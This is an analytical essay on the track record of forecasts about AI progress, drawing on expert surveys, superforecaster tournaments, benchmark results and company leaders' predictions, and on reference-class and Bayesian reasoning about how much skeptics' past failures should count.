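Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which was answered by 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those who received it. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and translating between languages. For 20 of the milestones, their combined forecast gave at least even odds that AI would reach each one within ten years.

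Alexander graded these answers about seven years later, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and judged them "just right" overall. The researchers had expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it did so in 2022, but it still had not mastered laundry or Angry Birds. So either researchers began to underestimate AI later, or they underestimate it only on some kinds of tasks.

Researchers surveyed in 2019 were much more optimistic about some individual tasks than those surveyed in 2016, but they didn't expect human-level AI any sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed forecasts from 296 of them. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 group had expected it by 2059. They gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the date moved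 later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

That date finally moved earlier after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They forecast that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. But they still expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 27-year wait was the longest for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

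The median date of about 2054 that Todd cites for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem comes from the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. In September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that forecast, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems also helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

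The way AI Impacts asks its questions may explain part of the error. Half of the respondents give the year in which an event will reach a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by a given year. In 2023 the first group expected to wait 17 years for an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task, and the second group expected to wait 34. Analysts must also fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. But halving a 30-year wait would still put the first solution around 2040.

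About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers who received the survey in 2023 replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, AI Impacts paid people to reply and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and expected human-level machines sooner. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates, but not close to 28 years earlier.

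### Superforecasters, experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, who had incentives to argue persuasively and forecast accurately.

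By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks and others had released the year before the forecasts; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages.

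Since mid-2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

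A 10% forecast isn't necessarily bad just because the event happened, since about one in ten such events should happen. The experts also disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter gave at least even odds by 2030, while the least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less. Some experts were therefore much less surprised by what had happened by 2026 than the median suggests.

Some of LEAP's percentages are easy to misread. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), points out that panelists had forecast what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of progress. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the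 panel to call it rapid. This problem doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts of test scores.

### How recent forecasts compare with results

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. He has long argued that AGI may arrive soon, so he has some incentive to show that progress was faster than expected. But he reports that his own forecasts mostly underestimated progress too.

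The table below includes some of the forecasts he discusses, with the institute's own figures where it has published them. It also includes two forecasts from a separate survey. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given success rate.

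| Measure | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Online survey, winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Online survey, winter 2024–25 | 60% | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
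| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast was far too low. The median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The test's problems change over time, so scores from different sets may not be comparable, but either figure is well above the forecast.

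The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the forecasts and the outcome for METR's measure. When the survey opened on April 20, the best time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts of all three groups implied that it would roughly double by the end of the year. It doubled on May 8, while the survey was still open, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

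Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better. But by the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on METR's measure. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

AI Digest's online survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), is the main evidence that forecasters can get AI progress about right. It collected forecasts from 421 people between the end of November 2024 and January 20, 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the survey's benchmarks, including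 one that tests AI research tasks. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

The people who chose to answer were probably following AI more closely than most, and they were forecasting only a year ahead, but their success shows that the rapid progress of 2025 was foreseeable. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts but lower than this group had expected for the end of 2025. The score reached 94% by September 2026.

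Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see the rise from 2% to 4% as small and expect the next rise to be small too.

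### GDP and employment

Forecasts about the whole economy have been much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A skeptic who said in 2025 that better test scores would not soon transform the economy was right.

It was a fairly easy forecast, though, because national output and employment change slowly. Many people agreed with it, so being right is only weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Effects on particular occupations also may not show up in national totals.

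AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most panelists thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue of $100 billion a year is a lot for two young companies, but it is only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Forecasters could therefore underestimate revenue and still be right about GDP.

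An older forecasting tournament on Metaculus produced a similar split. In an analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, a researcher found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The researcher warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. If the results are right, participants underestimated specifically what models would be able to do in tests.

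### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have more often predicted progress too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four of them wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The one correct forecast concerned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which a Google DeepMind system achieved.

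This is weak evidence about how often company leaders are wrong. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", so it selects for bold claims, and five is a small sample. Altman's forecast also doesn't specify when agents count as having "joined" a workforce, so another grader might have passed it.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That may be fair for short forecasts about software, but 18 months is three times as long as six. The same allowance would make longer forecasts almost impossible to prove wrong. Musk made his forecast in April 2024, about 20 months before its deadline, so tripling that time would mean it couldn't be counted as wrong until around April 2029.

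The leaders' record is also much worse outside software. Brooks lists executives' forecasts about self-driving cars, and none of the 18 that had come due came true. Company leaders may know about unreleased models, but that helps less in predicting how long it will take to put cars on the road in dozens of cities. Leaders also have investors and customers to impress, which gives them a reason to forecast fast progress.

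Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predicted far slower progress than the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence implied. Progress in mathematics and programming has since been faster than forecast, bringing it closer to the leaders' expectations. The forecasts about superintelligence have not yet been resolved.

### The selection that remains

Organizers of forecasting panels prefer questions that can be settled without dispute, so many of the questions are about benchmarks. Tasks with checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning, so the panels tend to ask about the abilities that AI companies find easiest to improve. If good judgment in unfamiliar situations could be measured, forecasts about it might have shown a smaller error, or one in the opposite direction.

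Benchmark scores also have faults. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, and that some models have trained on test questions. That training may have inflated some scores, but it can't explain the solution of a problem that nobody had solved before. The report, which language models mostly drafted and people checked, also says that too few forecasts have been settled to establish how far to trust the field's methods.

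Grading forecasts before they are due creates another bias. The experts' forecast of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 has already proved too low, but if they had said 90%, nobody could show before 2030 that they were too high. The same applies to the 2054 date for mathematics. An early review therefore finds mostly forecasts that were too slow, much as a list of settled claims that AI would never do something contains only failures. The tournament and the 2025 survey are less prone to this bias because their organizers graded questions that had come due, and the 2025 survey shows a smaller error than Todd's review.

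Many of the misses also share one cause. Better training in reasoning raised scores in mathematics and programming at about the same time, so forecasters who did not expect it were wrong on several questions at once. If the errors in ten forecasts had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8)). The true correlation is unknown, but more benchmarks of the same kind would add little information. More panelists would also add little, since they all lived through the same two years.

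### Were the skeptics the ones who were wrong?

The recorded forecasts support the claim that most forecasters, skeptical or not, expected benchmark progress to be slower than it was. They do not show how often skeptics in particular are wrong, because none of the collections separated people who had publicly predicted failure from the other forecasters.

Most of the forecasters who were too slow expected AI to succeed, but later than it did. The median LEAP expert thought AI would probably help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and was mistaken mainly about the date. Todd also underestimated this advance, even though he had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030. He gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, slightly below the median expert's 10%.

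The fact that nearly everyone guessed too low does not excuse the skeptics, because someone who expected progress to stop would have been further off than the rest. On the mathematics question, the experts who had given AI the highest chance of success by 2030 made the most accurate forecasts. But expecting fast change would have made forecasts less accurate on other questions, such as whether GDP would rise sharply or mass unemployment would occur by 2026.

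In 2025, readers were clearly justified in moving benchmark forecasts somewhat earlier to correct for the error, but forecasters have since begun to make this correction themselves. LEAP asks its members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level eight. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 levels and experts raised theirs by 0.20. If their latest forecasts already allow for past mistakes, readers who add the full correction again may expect progress too early.

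## Which past predictions resemble the next one?

No single group of past predictions is the right comparison for the next one, and different groups give opposite answers. For example, some computer scientists now doubt that AI agents can do original AI research by themselves. Compared with earlier doubts about deep learning, this doubt seems likely to be proved wrong soon. But the claim that agents will soon do such research also resembles seventy years of other promises about AI, which suggests a long wait. The best reason to prefer one comparison is that whatever made the earlier doubts fail or hold up is also present in the current case.

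### One case in many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a particular woman of 60 will live to 90. She smokes, she runs every morning, and both her parents lived past 90. Smokers, daily runners, and people with long-lived parents all have different survival rates. Narrowing the group until it matches her in every respect doesn't help, because she would be its only member and there would be no rate to look up.

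Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions has a version of it. He thinks part of the problem disappears if probability is always relative to some condition. The woman's chance of reaching 90 given that she smokes can then differ from her chance given that she runs, without the two conflicting. But he concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which number to use.

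Life insurers can tell which similarities between people matter because they have records of millions of lives, which show that smoking affects lifespan and the day of the week someone was born doesn't. Nobody has comparable records of skeptics' predictions about AI, so the data can't show which similarities between those predictions matter.

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that only some patterns in past cases can be extended to new ones. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men are. Goodman also invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. His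 solution was to prefer words like "green", which people have long used in successful predictions.

Doubts about AI raise the same puzzle in more ordinary words. Nearly all the doubts that clearly failed were about abilities with checkable results, so the record fits "doubted abilities soon arrive" and "doubted abilities with checkable results soon arrive" equally well. Only the first implies that AI will soon do original research, which takes an expert to judge. Goodman's solution doesn't help much, because neither phrase has a long history of successful use.

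A skeptic's doubt doesn't make a task easier for a machine, so the failure of earlier doubts seems a poor reason, by itself, to expect a new one to fail. The pattern can still carry over if skeptics keep making the same mistake, as Dreyfus and Litt did when they assumed that a machine would need the abilities a person uses. Anyone who uses earlier failures to dismiss a new doubt should be able to say which mistake the skeptic is repeating.

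### Four answers to one question

The table applies four classes to the question of whether AI agents will be able to do original AI research on their own within about three years.

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about deep learning since 2012 | Many of the best-known ones failed, often within a few years | Probably yes |
| Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s | All those that had come due by 2012 failed | Probably no |
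| Claims that a technology is impossible | Some failed badly and others are laws of physics | Depends on the reason given |
| Doubts about open-ended, physical or social tasks | Most have held up so far, with some clear exceptions | Probably no |

Past doubts about deep learning are a useful comparison because they concern the same technology as the new prediction. The count usually starts in 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But nobody has collected all the doubts since then, so we don't know how often they were wrong, and the claim that the next one will probably fail is a guess.

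### Missed deadlines for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, whose forecast about chess failed in 1967, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 no such machines existed or seemed close. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky said it had misquoted him.

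People may remember these cases because they failed, so a broader collection is more useful. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses one that two other researchers compiled through a systematic literature search. It contains 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which give a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

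Even among experts, gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years off is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proven wrong during their career. The data did not fit another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

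Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They compared the patterns in the two groups' predictions, not their accuracy, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. But when experts disagree by fifty years, their predictions can't mostly be right.

Their explanation draws on research into expert judgment, which finds that people predict well when they quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast next year's test scores get that feedback, while those who forecast human-level AI don't, which may partly explain why the forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey were close on most benchmarks.

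### Do AI promises always fail?

This history supports the opposite induction, which is that boosters have promised human-level AI for seventy years and have been wrong every time, so today's promises will fail too. Skeptics who find this convincing should hold it to the same standard they apply to Aschenbrenner's argument.

The cases behind it are better than his, because somebody searched for the forecasts systematically instead of picking failures. But until human-level AI exists, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must have failed, however sensible it was. That would be true even in the year before it arrived. Undated claims that AI will never do something have a similar problem, because they can be refuted but never confirmed, so all the settled ones are failures. A long run of missed dates is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show how much of the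 problem is left.

Simon and Minsky were mostly forecasting what programmers could do with hand-written rules, on computers far weaker than a modern phone. The failure of that approach is weak evidence about today's systems, which learn from examples. But like Simon and Minsky, today's forecasters lack feedback and have an interest in making the field look important. Those weaknesses are reasons to distrust a confident date for human-level AI, but not to expect that it will never come.

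Not every kind of AI promise fails. A computer did become world chess champion, though thirty years after Simon's deadline, and on one reasonable reading Schmidt's 2025 forecast about AI mathematicians was right to within months.

The two inductions are compatible. Skeptics were usually wrong about individual abilities, while boosters were wrong about when AI would have all of them. Both mistakes would occur if AI kept improving faster than skeptics expected but had further to go than boosters believed.

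### Claims that something is impossible

Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. They also mention perpetual motion machines, which the conservation of energy does rule out. The reason behind each claim matters much more than how often such claims fail on average. That average would be meaningless, because it would depend mainly on how many bad guesses and how many physical laws somebody included.

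Philosophers have offered reasons of this kind against AI. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. In 1961 John Lucas argued that a computer is such a system and that a person can see the truth of a statement the computer can't prove, so no computer can equal a human mind. Armstrong and Sotala reply that this treats a real program as a perfect reasoner that accepts everything its rules imply. A program might instead be more like a person, who can function despite holding inconsistent beliefs.

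Bruce Edmonds used a different theorem in 2008 to show that no algorithm can perform better than average in every possible circumstance. An AI could still do better than any person in every situation that people encounter, so the theorem does not rule out general intelligence. In both cases the mathematics is sound but rules out much less than it first appears to.

The present doubt about AI research is based on agents' observed failures, and nobody has offered a proof. That makes it much weaker than the law against perpetual motion but more reasonable than the engineer's remark.

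### Technical and social barriers

Narayanan and Kapoor group predictions by the kind of obstacle involved. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they argue that deep learning has overcome technical barriers, but that many of the remaining barriers are "socio-technical", meaning they lie partly in how people and institutions work.

They argue against *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an influential essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over decades of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation had beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search succeeded where programs built around human understanding of the game had not, and Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had put their own understanding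 of a problem into the methods that lost. If the lesson holds everywhere, an expert who says a field is too subtle for AI is probably repeating an old mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Sutton chose areas with clear right answers. They contrast these with car financing, where a team of data scientists struggled to define what their model should predict. A lender might care about missed payments, total profit or whether customers come back, and more computation doesn't settle which of these it should want. They add that people who expect AI to make professions obsolete are like a typewriter inventor announcing the end of writers. Both mistake the visible part of a job for the whole job, as Hinton did with radiology.

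Their reply is more convincing about institutions than about language. They described language processing as a highly circumscribed domain, like chess, but one reader objected that this was true only of particular language tasks. Language models have since learned to write essays and hold conversations on almost any subject, and these tasks are not circumscribed and have no single right answer. Anyone who expected AI to master only tasks with clear right answers would have wrongly ruled out these abilities.

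In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes another obstacle for physical and social tasks. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from its mistakes. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system improves. This would slow even a very capable model, and it helps explain why Brooks's forecasts about taxis did better than his remarks about GPT-3.

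Social barriers can change, though. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace set mainly by people and organizations. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a starting point and ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing too. A government might change its rules within months or leave them alone for decades, and AI skeptics' failed predictions give us almost no help in predicting which.

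### Work that a computer can't check

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with a larger team. The team took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

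The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers two points and one point out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own but gave up on them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers that the agents consulted along the way pointed out many of the flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

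Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. NeurIPS also rejects most papers by people, although usually not with such low scores. Developers have since released stronger models. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that this could have influenced their work. They recruited co-authors with other views, who disagreed about why the agents failed. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had got stuck on an early idea and could not use criticism. Better software around the model might fix the second problem sooner than the first.

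A later test had similar results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

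These results show a gap, but only results from several dates can show whether it is growing. Open-ended work can improve even while the gap grows. If a model's score rises from 20 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 5 to 25 on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 15 points to 65, although the open-ended score is five times higher. Older tests provide limited evidence of the trend. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to test AI on long, realistic tasks and finds that almost all had at least one serious shortcoming, such as not recording when people stepped in to help.

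One doubt that hasn't been refuted can matter more than many that have. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 20% at its original speed. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, making it only about 4.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Kapoor and Narayanan use it to argue that a few stubborn bottlenecks could hold back all of AI research. They leave open whether judgment in open-ended research will be one of those bottlenecks, since AI might improve a lot just through tasks whose results can be checked.

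### Boundaries that have fallen

People have drawn boundaries like this before, and AI has crossed some of them. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", steady work whose progress is fairly predictable, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as one example of a problem that needed insight. AI helped prove it in November 2026, decades before most surveyed researchers had expected AI to do mathematics of that kind. Many people had considered original mathematics creative work, quite unlike the exams that models were already passing.

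That is strong evidence against the claim that AI could not be original, but much weaker evidence against a boundary between checkable and open-ended work, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed years before these results that clear right answers matter, so they did not invent the distinction to explain the results away.

Still, the boundary is less sharp than "chasm" suggests. People, not a program, judged whether the raven in Alexander's stained-glass picture was on the woman's shoulder, yet image generators improved at such scenes. Developers have also trained models on human ratings for years. A mathematician has to choose a promising approach before there is a proof to check, so a model that solves a famous problem must have at least some ability to do this.

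Skeptics can also preserve a boundary by moving it. If they call every task that AI masters "verifiable" after the fact, no result could count against them. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing their test in advance, and they plan to repeat it with newer models. If the original authors begin accepting agents' papers, the doubt about AI research will have turned out to be wrong.

### Grounds for choosing a class

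A forecaster who can choose among four reference classes can pick the one that gives the answer he wants. Loose standards make this easier, and Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) describes how loose they had become. Taking the outside view originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at how often similar cases had turned out a certain way. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, noticed people using the phrase for extending trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds weird, and relying on intuition. By his rough guess, only 20% of uses involved a reference class. He complained that people were giving the other methods the good reputation of reference class forecasting, which those methods had not earned.

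Kokotajlo began his essay with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, meaning a rapid transformation after AGI arrives, so people must rely on the outside view to understand it. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count. He advised people to stop using the phrase "outside view" and name their method instead. A reviewer of the essay objected that the phrase still marks a useful distinction and that misuse is a poor reason to ban it. The reviewer's milder advice was to say more exactly what one means. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own advice.

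Kokotajlo accepts that a reference class should contain many cases that closely resemble the new one, and he calls looser comparisons analogies. By that standard, all four classes in the table are closer to analogies. They can still be useful, but they don't justify a precise percentage.

Past cases are a good analogy for a new one when they share a cause with it. For example, reinforcement learning suits tasks with checkable answers, which is a reason to expect faster progress in programming than in choosing research questions, regardless of who doubted either. Similarly, the need for real-world testing is a reason to expect delays with robots. Skeptics' past errors support a comparison with a new case only if the new doubt repeats an identifiable mistake.

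The forecaster should also define the class of past predictions before checking how they turned out, and then keep any that weaken the argument. Someone who cites taxis as evidence that physical tasks take longer than expected has to count Waymo's early start in San Francisco. Similarly, the doubts about predicting individual lives, which have largely held up, have to be counted alongside LeCun's mistake about the object on the table.

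Usually, only a few past cases closely resemble the new one. The two rejected papers are the closest precedents for an agent doing original AI research, but an agent that succeeded 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Broader classes contain more cases, but those cases resemble the new one less. When several defensible classes lead to different forecasts, as they do here, the final forecast should usually fall between them and be less confident than any one of them would suggest. Agents can already do the engineering that AI research requires, but their judgment is not yet good enough, and researchers have been measuring it for too short a time to know how fast it is improving.

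## How far should a run of failures move a probability?

Ten failed predictions by AI skeptics can justify anything from no change of mind to near certainty that the next one will fail. How far a reader should move depends on how the predictions were collected, whether they failed for separate reasons, and what the reader believed beforehand.

The main tool for answering this question is Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, suggests that Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, developed his ideas in the late 1740s in response to the philosopher David Hume, who had challenged people to explain how past experience can justify beliefs about the future.

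The rule for updating a probability is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, because the event is three times as likely to happen as not. A reader multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, use the example of a disease that 0.5% of people have. A test detects 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 2% of healthy people, so a positive result is about 50 times as likely for someone with the disease as for someone without it. This number is the likelihood ratio. A positive test raises the odds that a randomly chosen person has the disease from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 4, a probability of about 20%. Strong evidence can thus leave an unlikely hypothesis unlikely. Evidence with a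 likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it seems.

### Ten failures out of how many?

Suppose that either 80% or 20% of skeptics' claims about AI fail, and that somebody draws ten claims at random and all ten failed. The chance of this is about 11% if the high rate is right (0.8¹⁰) and about one in ten million if the low rate is (0.2¹⁰). The likelihood ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one in favor of the high rate. Even a reader who had thought the low rate a hundred times more likely should now favor the high rate by about 10,000 to one.

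Now suppose somebody searches 200 claims for ten failures to quote. About 160 of the claims will have failed if the high rate is correct, and about 40 if the low rate is correct. The search will almost certainly succeed either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the ten failures favor neither rate.

The table shows what happens in between, if the person quotes ten failures whenever the collection contains at least that many.

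| Claims searched | Likelihood ratio in favor of the 80% rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000,000 |
| 12 | About 123,000 |
| 30 | About 16 |
| 50 | About 1.8 |
| 200 | About 1 |

Ten failures are therefore very strong evidence if skeptics made a dozen claims, but almost no evidence if they made hundreds. Readers of a list like Aschenbrenner's don't know which row applies.

The same true statements can support opposite conclusions, depending on how they were selected. The forum post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a hypothetical coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but nobody knows which. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, the report favors a bias toward heads by 8 to 1. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven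 flips must have been tails, and the report favors a bias toward tails by 16 to 1. Similarly, readers could infer from a complete list of skeptics' failures that every claim missing from it had survived so far, but they can't infer this from a list of examples. As a partial remedy, the post suggests that people say how they chose their evidence, as Marcus and Davis did with their prompts for GPT-3.

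### Laplace's rule of succession

A more realistic calculation has to allow for any true failure rate from 0% to 100%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this in the eighteenth century. If *s* of *n* claims have failed, his rule of succession puts the probability that the next one will fail at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if ten out of ten claims have failed, the next has an 11/12 chance of failing, or about 92%. If ten out of thirty have failed, the chance is 11/32, or about 34%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the total number of claims, which is harder to settle when some claims have no deadline.

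Laplace's rule assumes that every failure rate was equally likely at the start. It also assumes that the order of the claims doesn't matter, so failures are no more likely early in the record than late. The second assumption would be wrong if skeptics' early doubts were about easy tasks, such as adding three trophies together, and their remaining doubts are about much harder ones, such as doing original research.

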